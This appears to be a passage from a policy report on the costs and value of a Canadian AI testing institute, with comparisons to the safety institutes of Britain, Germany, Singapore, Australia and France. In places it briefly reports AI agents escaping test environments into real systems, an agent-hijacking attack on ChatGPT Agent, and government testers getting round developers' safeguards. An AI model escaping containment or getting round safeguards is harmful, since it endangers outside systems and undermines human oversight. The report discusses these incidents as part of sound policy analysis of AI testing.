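The savings are smallest for the most valuable tests, which have to stay secret. An institute still has to write its own tasks, build or rent its own ranges, and employ people who can tell whether a model failed because it lacked the ability or because the software was set up badly.

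### Keeping the model contained

In 2026, AI agents under test reached real systems outside their test environments several times. An institute that tests agents now has to pay for measures to prevent this and to detect it quickly if it happens.

Disconnecting the test from the internet, as the UK institute did for Zero Energy, is the simplest precaution, but it makes the test less realistic. It also doesn't fix weaknesses in the institute's own systems, which an agent might use to move from one part to another.

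AISI has described a search for such weaknesses in its own research environment. One AI model found a chain of them that let an ordinary user reach other people's work and data. The institute has since fixed the fault that made the attack possible. Finding the chain cost less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project cost less than £1,000. But the models also produced many unimportant reports, and only the most experienced engineers could pick out the serious ones. Having models analyse the source code was easy to set up but took more human time than any other method.

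Any organisation can practise containment on its own infrastructure without owning a frontier model, as Woodward and Rogoyski argue, but doing so is expensive for a small team. Finding a hole in a test environment takes much the same engineers as building a cyber range. Even a single range needs isolation, monitoring and somebody on call. Ten ranges don't need ten times as much, so a country that runs only a few tests pays more for each one.

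Other parts of government may also have to pay. Britain's 2026 Budget set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. Such incidents can happen in any company that uses agents, so only part of this money counts as a cost of testing. In Canada, the Cyber Centre would be the obvious body for similar work.

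Canada could avoid most of these costs by choosing tests that don't require giving the model any tools, such as measuring how well it imitates a voice or whether it answers harmful requests in Canadian French. The testing team would still have to protect its data and unpublished questions, but ordinary office security would be enough for much of that.

### What Britain spends

The UK institute, which had a much larger budget, began in April 2023 as a task force with about £100 million, according to Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*. By February 2024, ten months later, it was testing models before release. A country that started now might need longer, because many of the simple tests that were informative then are now too easy for models to tell evaluators much.

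Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the government gave the institute another £240 million in June 2025. The institute says its budget is £66 million a year, so that sum would last just over three and a half years. In October 2026 the Treasury added £120 million without specifying a period. Spread over three years, that would raise the annual budget by about 60%. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the increase to concern about cyber attacks, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during tests.

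For this money Britain has more than 100 technical staff, according to the AI Security Institute, along with teams for policy, strategy and operations. The technical staff probably account for a fairly small part of the budget. If they cost an average of £128,000 each in pay and pensions, 100 of them would cost about £13 million, a fifth of the total, and 150 would cost about £19 million. The rest has to cover other staff, computing, contractors, secure facilities and grants.

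The British institute therefore spends up to £660,000 for each technical employee, or about C$1.2 million at an assumed C$1.85 to the pound. If Canada spent its C$10 million a year in the same proportions, it could employ about eight technical staff, or 12 if the British institute's technical staff number closer to 150.

The US centre seems to operate on far less. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column from September 2026, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about C$14 million. Araujo and colleagues report that it had the same budget in 2024, with around a dozen staff. The centre has still tested unreleased models, so a small budget doesn't rule out pre-release testing. But it can borrow experts and classified facilities from the rest of the American government, and the developers are American companies. Canada's institute would have to get similar help from the Cyber Centre, and it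 would still need the developers' consent.

### Hiring the testers

The UK AI Security Institute's pay gives some idea of what Canada would have to offer. The table uses the midpoint of each salary band in the institute's August 2026 job advert, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, plus the employer's pension contribution of 28.97% of base salary. It leaves out payroll taxes.

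| Level | Salary | Cost with pension | In Canadian dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £70,000 | £82,000 | C$151,000 |
| 4 | £90,000 | £104,000 | C$192,000 |
| 5 | £110,000 | £128,000 | C$237,000 |
| 6 | £130,000 | £152,000 | C$280,000 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £167,000 | C$308,000 |

These salaries are well above the usual civil service rates. At the top level, the £145,000 consists of a £74,605 base salary and a £70,395 "technical allowance". Canada would probably need a similar exception, because most federal salaries follow scales that the Treasury Board negotiates with unions. The National Research Council is a separate employer, so it may have more freedom to pay testers well than the industry department does.

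Leading developers can still offer higher pay, often including company shares. The UK institute competes by offering influence over government policy and the chance to work with models before their release, and it has recruited leaders who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Canada can also offer influence, but it has no known pre-release access. It may have to hire its first few testers by promising access that their work would help secure.

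Security clearance further limits who can be hired. The British post requires clearance, which the UK institute will sponsor, but applicants should normally have lived in the UK for the past five years. A similar rule in Canada would exclude many recent arrivals at its AI laboratories, which recruit worldwide. Canada's institute could have those people test public and open-weight models, and keep cleared staff for unreleased models and secret intelligence. That works in a large team, but a team of ten would have trouble filling gaps when somebody left.

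Secondments could help with the shortage. A British engineer who spent a year in Ottawa could teach a Canadian team to build and contain a range much faster than the team could learn from a manual. The UK institute already takes people on secondment, but in October 2026 the two governments promised only to explore exchanges. A Canadian seconded to the UK might also be barred by the residence rule unless Britain accepted a Canadian clearance. Developers, who know the newest models best, could also lend staff, though someone on loan from OpenAI, for example, should not help judge an OpenAI model.

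The three national AI institutes would speed up some of this work. Their researchers already study leading models, know how to design an experiment and would probably need little training to use Inspect. They are less likely to know how to defend a company network or handle secret material, so Canada would do better to look to the Cyber Centre and private security companies for cyber tests. The institutes would also need time to build a team. Amii took much of a year to set up its new safety programme.

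The government has also made hiring harder for itself by funding LawZero, which needs many of the same researchers in Montréal.

### An illustrative Canadian budget

The Canadian institute's C$50 million over five years comes to C$10 million a year. If it spent all of that on staff, it could employ 50 people at C$200,000 each, which is about what a level 4 employee costs in Britain. But it has other commitments, so the table makes several deductions. The first assumes that CIFAR's C$27 million comes out of the original C$50 million. The others are assumptions about what a small testing programme would need.

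| Item | Cost per year | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| Average annual budget | | C$10.0 million |
| Research grants and other work through CIFAR | C$5.4 million | C$4.6 million |
| Model use and computing | C$0.8 million | C$3.8 million |
| Secure environment, outside range builders and human baselines | C$0.8 million | C$3.0 million |
| Five people for policy, foreign partners and administration | C$1.0 million | C$2.0 million |

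The remaining C$2 million would pay for ten testers, or eight if they cost as much as British level 5 staff. Canada would get about as many by spending in the same proportions as Britain. But the C$4.6 million also has to fund the National Research Council's research projects. If projects unrelated to testing cost C$1 million a year, the money left would pay for only five testers.

Five people could take part in joint tests and read other countries' results properly, but they would struggle to do much more. Ten could also specialise in one field. If they chose cyber attacks, a range like Zero Energy could take up a fifth of the team's working year, assuming again that it needs five people for five months. Running the tests, checking the results and watching the agents would take more time on top of that.

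Testing in other languages would leave the team more time. The Network's multilingual exercise started with 699 prompts. If two French speakers each spent three minutes on every answer from two models, they would need about 140 hours in total, which would cost C$10,500 at C$75 an hour. Translating the prompts and investigating doubtful answers would add to the cost, but the team could afford to repeat the test several times a year.

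The largest deduction is for grants, and the government chose to divide the budget that way. Britain funds outside research too. The UK institute's first Challenge Fund had £5 million and offered up to £200,000 a project, according to SC Media UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*. Its Alignment Project has more than £27 million, of which £5.6 million comes from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. But these sums are small compared with several years of the institute's £66 million annual budget, and some of the money comes from outside government. In Canada, more than half of the original budget goes through CIFAR. Moving C$1 million a year from grants to testing would pay for five more testers but leave CIFAR with about five fewer projects of average size.

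The C$50 million announced in June 2026 could make a bigger difference. If it is new money spent over five years, the institute will have C$20 million a year. If all of the increase went to testing, with C$2 million a year for computing, security and outside help, the other C$8 million would pay for 40 more testers, for a total of 50. By British proportions, the total would be nearer 20. The UK institute had dozens of researchers in 2024, when it was already testing unreleased models in several fields. Canada could therefore probably afford a small version of full pre-release testing, provided that developers supplied the models and the institute could hire the people.

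If CIFAR instead received the same share of the new money as it did of the old, C$4.6 million a year would remain. After spending another C$1 million on computing and security, the institute could add 18 testers to its first ten. With 28 testers, it could specialise in two or three fields but would have too few people to test every important model in each field before release.

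## What have other middle powers chosen?

By October 2024, Britain, the United States, Japan, the EU, Singapore, France and Canada each had an AI safety institute or a similar body. Araujo and colleagues compared them that month and called the British, American and Japanese institutes a "first wave". These were technical government bodies that dealt only with the safety of advanced AI and had no regulatory powers. They mainly ran evaluations, but they also did research, worked on standards, and cooperated with companies and other governments.

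There was too little public information to tell whether the Canadian and Singaporean bodies would turn out the same way. France's government emphasized innovation more than the others did. Araujo and colleagues thought France might start a second wave of institutes more focused on AI's benefits, which could appeal to developing countries.

That forecast now looks half right. Germany has told its new institute to assess the opportunities of advanced AI as well as the risks, and Australia's government presents safety as a way to get more people to use AI. But both countries' institutes still plan to devote much of their work to the dangers of advanced models, and neither has regulatory powers.

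In the table, "not found" means that a search turned up nothing, while items marked "not checked" may well be public.

| Country | Start and host | Budget and staff | Mandate and legal powers | Published test work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | June 2026, in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources | A$29.9 million, period not found; headcount not found | Test models, support regulators, shape international rules; no enforcement powers | Ran models in two joint tests in 2025, before the institute opened |
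| France | February 2025, as a group of four existing bodies under two government offices | Not found | Evaluate AI risks, support regulators; no enforcement powers | Ran models in the 2025 agent test |
| Germany | August 2026, in two existing federal agencies | Budget undecided; headcount not found | Assess advanced models, advise the government; no enforcement powers | Not found |
| India | Not checked | Not checked | Mandate not checked; no enforcement powers | Not checked |
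| Japan | February 2024, under the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation | Budget unclear in 2024; headcount not checked | Evaluations and standards; no enforcement powers | Repeated part of the 2025 multilingual test |
| Kenya | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Took part in joint tests, with no documented model runs |
| Singapore | May 2024, in the existing Digital Trust Centre | $37 million to set up the centre in 2022; present budget and headcount not checked | Research, with a growing focus on evaluations; no enforcement powers | Led the 2025 multilingual test |
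| South Korea | Not checked | Not checked | Mandate not checked; no enforcement powers | Ran models in the 2025 agent test |

Sources disagree about whether Kenya has an institute. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) lists Kenya among the countries that have one, and Kenya belongs to the Network. But Kenya isn't one of the 11 jurisdictions where Schwab and colleagues found an evaluation body. They counted only bodies named in a law, strategy or other official document, so they could have missed one. Germany and India were not among the Network's ten members in late 2025, so they did not take part in its joint tests.

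### Four ways to organise the work

A government can build a testing body with its own staff, as Britain did. It can also set up an office to coordinate existing laboratories, pay outside researchers, or place its testers inside a regulator. Many countries combine these designs. Canada, for example, has a small office and a large research fund.

A testing body can run the same tests on every new model and keep the results secret, but the government has to recruit a team. A coordinating office can start sooner because its experts are already employed and have laboratories, though their other duties limit the time they can spend on frontier models. A research fund is the easiest to set up, and it pays for new ideas more readily than for routine tests.

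Germany has put its testers closest to regulators. Its National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to create an institute, during a public debate over whether attackers could use Claude Mythos against the country's financial system. The industry association Bitkom describes the institute as explicitly modelled on Britain's, according to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenlights an AI Safety Institute*. It formally opened in Berlin on 31 August, but for now it is a virtual body that draws on two existing agencies.

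The two agencies divide the work by type of danger, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start*. The Federal Office for Information Security handles attacks and misuse, and the Federal Network Agency handles unintended errors, such as a medical system that overlooks a tumour on an X-ray. This division will be hard to maintain because an event can be both an error and an attack, as when an AI agent breaks out of a test and into a real company's systems, which several did in 2026.

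Both agencies also enforce rules, and the Federal Network Agency coordinates German enforcement of the EU's AI Act. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, warn that the institute could lose access to models because of these enforcement roles. A developer that shares an unreleased model in confidence may fear that the Federal Network Agency will use the findings to ask the European Commission to take action against it. Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute might share only general findings with the two agencies, without confidential information about particular developers.

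Wählisch has the opposite worry, that nobody will have to act on what the institute finds. He wants Germany to settle in advance which authority can demand a correction and when the public should hear about a danger. The government could meet both concerns by keeping routine results confidential and publishing a threshold above which the institute must alert a regulator, so that developers know beforehand which results would be reported.

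Separating testing from regulation doesn't guarantee access to models. The UK institute has no regulatory powers, yet Anthropic reportedly launched Mythos 5.1 without first giving the institute access to it.

Germany hasn't decided on the institute's permanent legal form or its budget. Proposals range from €60 million a year to at least €75 million, roughly what Britain spends. To help with hiring, Pralle and colleagues suggest a limited company owned by the federal government, citing the federal innovation agency SPRIND as an example. Federally funded bodies normally can't pay their staff more than comparable federal employees, but a 2023 law lets SPRIND do so for compelling reasons. It also lets the agency manage 30% of its annual federal funding more flexibly, including by carrying money over into later years. Canada could use a similar law to pay testers more without changing salaries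 across the civil service. Setting up a company wouldn't be enough, because SPRIND's exemptions come from the 2023 law.

Germany wants its own institute even though the EU's AI Office can already evaluate models. Pralle and colleagues note that national security remains each member state's responsibility, whereas the AI Act defines systemic risk by its effect on the EU market. Until the institute builds its own capacity, Germany will depend largely on what foreign partners choose to share, much as Canada does.

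### Singapore: testing in many languages

In May 2024 Singapore made its existing Digital Trust Centre the national AI safety institute instead of founding a new organisation. Nine months later, Singapore was leading the Network's multilingual test.

Multilingual testing suits Singapore, because the exercise included English, Malay and Mandarin, three of its four official languages. Testers in London might never notice a safeguard that fails in Malay, but the failure would matter in Singapore. The members could also do the work without help from American developers, because they tested open-weight models. These advantages probably influenced Singapore's choice.

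Running the models took few resources. The exercise used 699 prompts, ten languages including English, and two models, so it could produce at most about 14,000 answers. Designing a common method and getting the other members to apply it was harder, and Singapore gained that experience by leading.

Singapore's government has also published a good deal of advice on testing. Schwab and colleagues found that Singapore's AI Verify framework is one of very few government toolkits to name specific technical attacks that testers should try. The framework was also the only document they found outside the EU that calls for assessing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks before a model is released. A 2026 "starter kit" covers applications built on language models. Many more companies develop these applications than develop the models themselves.

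Companies are free to ignore all this advice. The government has proposed a baseline set of required safety tests and, eventually, a system of accreditation, but neither is in force. Its firmest commitment is the promise in its 2023 national AI strategy to test frontier models itself. The multilingual test did not fulfil that promise, because the models it covered were not at the frontier.

### Australia: a late start

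Australia announced its institute on 25 November 2025, two years after the Bletchley summit. MLex (2025) reports that the government planned to have it running in early 2026. It became operational on 2 June, according to Digital Watch's *Australia launches AI Safety Institute to boost trust in AI adoption*.

Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science and technology, gave the government's reasons in his *AI Safety Forum* speech that July. He called a lack of public trust the greatest threat to Australia's success with AI. He also argued that by the time the evidence for some frontier risks is undeniable, it may be too late to get ahead of them.

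The institute has no regulatory powers because the government wants existing regulators to deal with AI in their own fields, including medical products, consumer law and workplace safety. The institute's job is to tell them what the technology can do. This avoids the German conflict between confidential testing and enforcement, as long as the regulators have adequate laws and use them.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) planned to give priority to hiring technical experts who could start assessing frontier models, according to planning papers it released under freedom of information law. By July, the team included people who had worked at the UK institute and Google DeepMind. Charlton said the team was already testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month. He didn't name the models or say whether any were unreleased, and a search found no published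 results from this work.

Australia's AI Safety Institute has memorandums of understanding with frontier developers, and its technical partners include the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence agency, according to the institute's *About us* page. Australia got access to Mythos through that agency, so the institute may have an easier route to the model than its Canadian counterpart, although there's no evidence that it has used that route.

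In May 2026 Australia signed agreements with the British and Canadian institutes. Charlton said they would give Australia access to shared testing methods, expertise and intelligence on risks. He was clear about what Australia hoped to gain from Britain, whose institute has years of experience, but said less about Canada. Australia and Canada don't yet have much frontier testing to offer each other, but they jointly lead the Network's research on synthetic content, which would be an obvious place to start cooperating.

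The Australian institute has a narrower focus in its own research. It is working with the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, to study what happens when many companies' AI agents interact. An error or malicious instruction could pass from one agent to the next, even if each company had checked its own agent carefully. The institute is also supporting CSIRO, the national science agency, in a project on how people can supervise and check very capable AI systems.

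Critics doubted that Australia was doing enough. Before the institute opened, hey.paris asked what it would offer its partners and suggested it find a speciality, such as testing how models handle Indigenous names or regional accents. The research on groups of agents may become one. After Charlton's speech, Weatherall (2026), in *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI*, called for more ambition.

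The budget supports the critics' view. If the A$29.9 million has to last four years, the institute has about A$7.5 million a year. At the British institute's ratio of technical staff to budget, and assuming A$2 to the pound, that would pay for about six technical staff. Six people could not test models thoroughly in all the fields its job adverts covered: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, cyber attacks, loss of control, influence on public opinion and broader systemic risks.

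Australian researchers ran models in two of the Network's joint tests in 2025, before their government had announced an institute. Canada already had an institute but has no documented model runs in either test. A country without an institute can evidently take part in joint testing if its existing laboratories are willing and able, and founding one doesn't ensure that a country will take part.

### France: an office over existing laboratories

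France created its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) in February 2025. It brings together four existing bodies and isn't a separate legal entity. The four are ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency; Inria, a computer science research institute; LNE, a testing laboratory; and PEReN, a government unit that analyses digital platforms. The economy ministry's enterprise directorate and the prime minister's office for defence and national security jointly steer them.

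The French state already had most of the expertise it needed, which probably explains INESIA's design. INESIA uses that expertise to represent France in the Network and to give technical help to the national authorities responsible for the EU's AI Act. There are at least 16 of these authorities, according to LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l'IA* (2026), and few of them could afford a team of AI testers.

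The members began work in 2025 but had no common plan until the following year, when they announced 11 projects for 2026 and 2027. One will give regulators testing tools. Another will build an open-source library for checking how well software detects AI-generated text, images, sound and video. Canada has also directed work on deepfake detection, so it could use the library instead of building its own.

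SEPIA, a project led by ANSSI, covers the security of AI products. Its members are cataloguing known attacks and defences, and will then develop penetration tests that outside auditors can use to check whether somebody can break into an AI product. The British cyber ranges instead test whether a model can break into other systems, so SEPIA is not a substitute for them.

INESIA's plans for frontier risks are less advanced. LeMagIT notes that the public generally has to take developers' word for what their models can do in cyber attacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. INESIA wants to provide an independent check. It will first identify the most relevant research, assess ways to reduce the risks and assemble test data.

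Two announcements since then show that France is still developing its methods. In August 2026 ANSSI, which was receiving many requests to assess AI systems, sought a contractor to review its approach to future evaluations, according to La Lettre's *L'Anssi cherche un prestataire pour expertiser sa méthode* (2026). By the start of October Inria had launched a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI, as LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026) reports. An outside review is sensible before auditors rely on a method, but it also means that regular testing is still some way off.

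France and Germany agreed in July to cooperate more closely on evaluating the most advanced models. Alliancy's *La France et l'Allemagne coordonnent l'évaluation des modèles d'IA* (2026) points out that their declaration contains no specific projects or funding.

Canada's institute is more like INESIA than like the British one, since it also relies on existing research organisations. But France made its cybersecurity agency a full member of INESIA. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security is not one of the three organisations that share the Canadian institute's work, although it is the one with access to Mythos.

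### What governments have enacted

Few governments have backed their institutes with law. Schwab and colleagues searched the laws, official guidance, strategies and bills of the twenty middle powers up to 30 July 2026. They found 101 documents on general-purpose AI and coded 382 provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. They also recorded when a full search found nothing on a subject. Outside experts checked the findings for each country.

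Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions address at least three of the four subjects, but only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation, only six are in binding law. Ninety let companies or agencies assess themselves, and 30 allow for an independent outside assessor. Most provisions that require a safety test don't define what counts as passing.

Another 23 of the evaluation provisions create institutes, testing programmes or similar capacity without requiring anyone to submit to a test, including Canada's 2026 promise to expand its institute. Schwab and colleagues report that the government has since renamed it the Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science institute. A Canadian expert told them that the National Research Council had recently advertised for a frontier-model evaluation function, which could be the first visible sign of a permanent testing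 team.

The paper is inconsistent about South Korea. According to its summary, only the EU places a binding evaluation duty on model developers, but its detailed findings say that Article 30 of Korea's 2025 framework law also covers them. This may be because the Korean law applies to AI businesses generally, including those that only use other companies' models. Korea has gone further than most middle powers in regulating AI, but it has not given its safety institute any enforcement powers.

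Japan gets some of the same effect through government purchasing. Under a 2026 guideline, suppliers of generative AI to the government must show that their systems meet its requirements. Checks take place before a system is used and again after any major model update. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". Canadian companies may be less deferential, but Canada's government could write similar conditions into its contracts without a new AI law.

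The Australian state of New South Wales requires its agencies to follow an assessment framework that covers whether an AI system resists being shut down and whether it shows signs of deception or self-preservation. This gives the state more control over its agencies' systems than Australia's national institute has over any developer.

The mapping describes documents, so it can't show how well anyone carries out the tests. It also leaves out defence and national security, where governments may do some of their most important testing. The number of provisions is a poor measure of strength, because one law can matter more than a dozen guidelines. But what happened to the British and Canadian institutes in 2026 is consistent with the main finding that almost all these institutes depend on voluntary cooperation.

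### Countries without an institute

Schwab and colleagues found no evaluation body in Brazil, Chile, Israel, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Taiwan or the United Arab Emirates. It is unclear whether any of these governments considered an institute and rejected it. South Africa, for example, withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026, but that may be weak evidence of its view on testing.

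Chile offers the clearest argument for doing without an AI safety institute. A bill that would require companies to evaluate AI has been before its legislature since 2024. Universities, businesses and civil society groups opposed the government's revised text, and the administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported it. One Chilean expert argued that regulators who know their sectors can keep up with the technology better than a legislature can. For instance, the national consumer agency recommended that companies be open about their use of AI, and chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves as AI. The expert accepted that rules made this way have less democratic authority.

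The United Arab Emirates also relies on existing regulators. Its central bank expects licensed financial institutions to have qualified outsiders review their AI suppliers' cybersecurity every year.

Sector regulators are a sensible choice for problems that customers or inspectors can see, but they are less suited to finding out whether a new model can design an attack on a power grid. A country without its own testers has to rely on foreign results for that, and a bank supervisor or consumer agency may not have the expertise to judge those results.

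Switzerland has an evaluation body but no rules on evaluating general-purpose AI. An expert reviewer attributed the lack of rules to the EU's AI Act, which can apply to companies outside the EU. Canada could also benefit somewhat from the Act when a developer responds by changing a model for every market. But the EU's regulators would have no duty to look for dangers specific to Canada.

### Where they stand on the four levels

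On the public evidence, none of the eight countries in the table does full pre-release testing. Singapore ranks highest, as a specialised tester of safeguards in different languages. This ranking is based on Singapore's ability to design and lead tests, because it has not yet published comparable results for the newest models.

Australia, France, Japan and South Korea have all run models in joint tests. Australia may belong higher if its institute is testing frontier models, as Charlton says. France is working towards specialised testing of AI products' security. Kenya is at the low end of joint testing, next to Canada. Germany is still at the level of reading others' results, although its information security office has expertise that could help it move up quickly. Too little is known about India's testing to place it.

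These levels measure what a country can do, but a country could test a great deal without making anyone safer. Wählisch suggests better measures of success, such as whether an evaluation led a company to change its model, helped an authority prevent an incident, or improved the defences of critical infrastructure. No evidence of such results has come to light for any of the eight. Without it, it's impossible to say whether Singapore's specialisation has done more good than France's help for regulators or Chile's reliance on its consumer agency.

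It is unclear whether budgets explain the differences between these institutes, because most of their current spending is unknown. Age explains some of the differences. Germany's institute is only a few months old, so it would be unfair to expect published results yet. Singapore's centre was founded in 2022, before it took on AI safety, which helps explain why it could lead an international test within nine months of taking on that work. Canada's institute is about two years old.

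## Does testing bring influence, or would the money do more good elsewhere?

A government that pays for its own tests may want influence as well as information. Developers might fix what its testers find, other institutes might adopt its methods, and other governments might act on its warnings. All three have happened to some extent, but mostly for Britain and the United States. A smaller country might do more good by spending the money on something else.

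### Fixes that followed a government test

In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the US centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. The testers combined the flaws with a way of hijacking AI agents, which could have let an attacker take over a session and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day. The company also strengthened its safeguards against biological misuse after the UK institute found ways round them. Anthropic reported the same month that government testers had found a general way round its safeguards, and that it had redesigned part of them as a result.

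These are the companies' own accounts, and both companies benefit from looking responsive. But the accounts describe specific flaws and repairs, which makes them the best evidence that testing can change a product. The companies already wanted secure products, and the testers helped them. Persuading a developer to delay a profitable model would be much harder, and no clear case of a government test doing that is publicly known. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview on its own judgement.

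Legal power can achieve more than testing alone. Fable 5 returned with tighter safeguards less than three weeks after the export directive of June 2026, although another company, rather than a government tester, had reportedly found the weakness.

### Shared methods and other governments

A small country can influence testing methods more easily, because other testers can adopt a good one without a developer's permission. Inspect, the British test software, is the clearest example. Britain has also tried to set the standard for how testers work. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said Britain would publish best practice on evaluating models at the institutes' next meeting in July, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

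Canada's best claim to this sort of influence comes from leading the Network's work on synthetic content with Australia. The two countries drafted the research agenda that the Network published in July 2025, which gave them some say in what other members study. At the time, Australia had not announced an institute, and neither country had published a test of a frontier model. Expertise in the subject and a willingness to organise the work were apparently enough to get them that role. It's unclear what the agenda has changed since, and no public evidence connects it to a new law or to a developer's decision to label AI-generated images.

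Governments probably want usable testing methods. Schwab and colleagues found that most government provisions requiring a safety test don't define what counts as passing. If Canada worked out a sensible pass mark for safeguards against voice cloning, several governments might copy it.

The UK institute's evaluation of Mythos Preview is the best evidence that a test can influence other governments. Kendall told reporters in April that many countries were "extremely interested in working with us" to learn from the institute. She wanted to work with France, Germany and Canada, among others. As a minister, she had reason to exaggerate foreign interest in her department's work, but later events support her. Australia signed an agreement with the British institute in May, Germany decided in June to found an institute modelled on it, and Canada renewed its partnership in October.

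Some of this would have happened anyway, because governments would have worried about Mythos whoever had tested it. The evaluation gave them a source of advice, but it gave Britain no obvious power over the United States. Kendall took care to say that working with other countries would not weaken Britain's relationship with Washington. Reuters notes that five American companies control about 70% of the world's AI computing power.

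Canada's government doesn't seem to regard testing as its main source of influence. In September, a reporter asked Evan Solomon whether Canada was taking a leading role in international efforts to regulate AI, including a proposed technology stability board. Global News' *Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety, minister says* reports that he mentioned planned rules on chatbots and the C$150 million for Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI, but it doesn't report any mention of the institute in his answer.

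### Leicht's case against trying to steer developers

Anton Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (January 2026) that middle powers have very little influence over frontier development and should stop acting as if they had more. Leicht is a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. The essay covers laws, treaties and lobbying, and doesn't discuss government testing bodies. But a country that tests models in order to influence their developers relies on much the same assumption he rejects.

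He begins with the reasoning of safety advocates, who believe that the worst dangers come from developing frontier models, which happens in the United States and China. Advocates elsewhere therefore try to influence that development through their own countries. They promote laws that foreign developers must obey to enter the market, and they ask governments to sign treaties.

Leicht thinks this rarely works. The EU's AI Act is the most ambitious attempt, and he expects developers to get the US government's help in resisting any of its rules they find too burdensome. He isn't sure that the Act's transparency rules achieve much more than California's Senate Bill 53. He thinks the United Nations has even less power, because it can't restrain a great power against its will.

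He also expects foreign influence to decline. A country can most easily shape a foreign industry when mid-level officials work out the rules and few others are paying attention. AI now gets the attention of presidents and voters, and the US government watches closely for foreigners who try to regulate its technology companies.

Trying to gain influence also has drawbacks. American opponents of AI regulation can dismiss safety measures as European imports. In the middle powers, advocates who ask a government to use its limited leverage on a global cause lose credibility with politicians who want help with national problems. The AI safety movement also has too few skilled people and too little money to do everything.

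Leicht would rather see work on problems that middle-power governments can do something about. Criminals may use AI against rich middle powers early on, because those countries are slow to build defences. American AI companies may also take over work that local people do now, and the local government would have trouble taxing the profits. He therefore recommends defences against misuse and a serious economic strategy. A country that grew stronger in this way might eventually influence frontier development.

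Leicht is persuasive about the limits of regulation from abroad, though his prediction about the EU is still untested. The European Commission could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until August 2026, seven months after he wrote. His argument is weaker against voluntary testing. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to the 2025 tests and then fixed the flaws, though no foreign law required them to. His point about scarce staff still applies, because a Canadian engineer who spends the year testing frontier models can't also spend it protecting hospital networks.

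### From adoption to a $500 billion model

In February 2026 Leicht developed the economic side of his argument in *The Race Worth Winning*, written with Dean Ball, who has worked on AI policy at the White House. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers can still compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. That plan requires a steady supply of models. The first open problem listed in the Foundation for American Innovation's published summary is how a country could guarantee its access to imported frontier AI.

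By May, Leicht expected access to frontier models to become scarce. Developers were holding back dangerous models and feared distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of theirs. In *Cut Off*, Leicht adds that a developer short of computing power can serve a new country only by serving other customers less. A large market therefore gives a country less bargaining power than it did with ordinary software, which costs almost nothing to copy. He also expected the US government to use its control over access in unrelated disputes, such as trade talks.

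The export directive came a month later. That weekend, Leicht (2026) worked out in *The Moonshot* what a group of allied democracies would need to build their own frontier model. He argues that a country needs a frontier model it controls if the best models give their owners a decisive advantage and allies can't rely on the United States to share them. He estimates the cost at about $500 billion over four years.

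| Item | Leicht's estimate |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips, with data centres to house them | $275–300 billion |
| Rented and repurposed computing until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Energy and improvements to the grid | $13 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| American AI agents to help with the early research | $3 billion |
| Subsidies and payments to keep public support | $80 billion |

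The items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion, though Leicht warns that his computing figures could be far off. The staff budget includes about $2.5 billion for some seven founders, which is more than Canada's whole 2024 AI package. If Canada paid a tenth of the total, it would spend about C$70 billion (at C$1.40 to the US dollar), or 1,400 times the original budget of its AI safety institute.

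Leicht doesn't expect governments to do this. Reed, who interviewed him that June for the podcast 80,000 Hours, introduces him as someone who thinks middle powers should build their own frontier models, but in the interview Leicht said he was "not sold that this is the right thing to do". He would still prefer the United States to build the models while its allies supply what they are good at, such as chipmaking equipment and manufacturing. He would support the project if Washington blocked that arrangement and governments were willing to pay. He thought even a six-month delay would add at least $100 billion to the price.

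No plausible cut to Canada's testing budget would make a difference to the $500 billion project, so the project isn't a realistic alternative use of the money. The estimate is more useful as a warning about the smaller sums governments spend in the name of AI sovereignty.

### Cheaper ways to protect a country

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend much cheaper measures. In the table, the amounts in US dollars are their rough estimates, and those in Canadian dollars are the government's commitments.

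| Use of the money | Rough cost | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated access guarantees | Mostly diplomatic effort | Continued use of the best models | A later US government could break them |
| Domestic hosting, with an open-weight fallback | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Important services keep running if a foreign supplier withdraws | The models trail the frontier |
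| Model adapted to a national language | Less than $10 million each | Serves people whom large developers neglect | Depends on somebody else's open-weight model |
| Basic cyber security | No estimate | Fewer easy targets | Gives no warning of new abilities |
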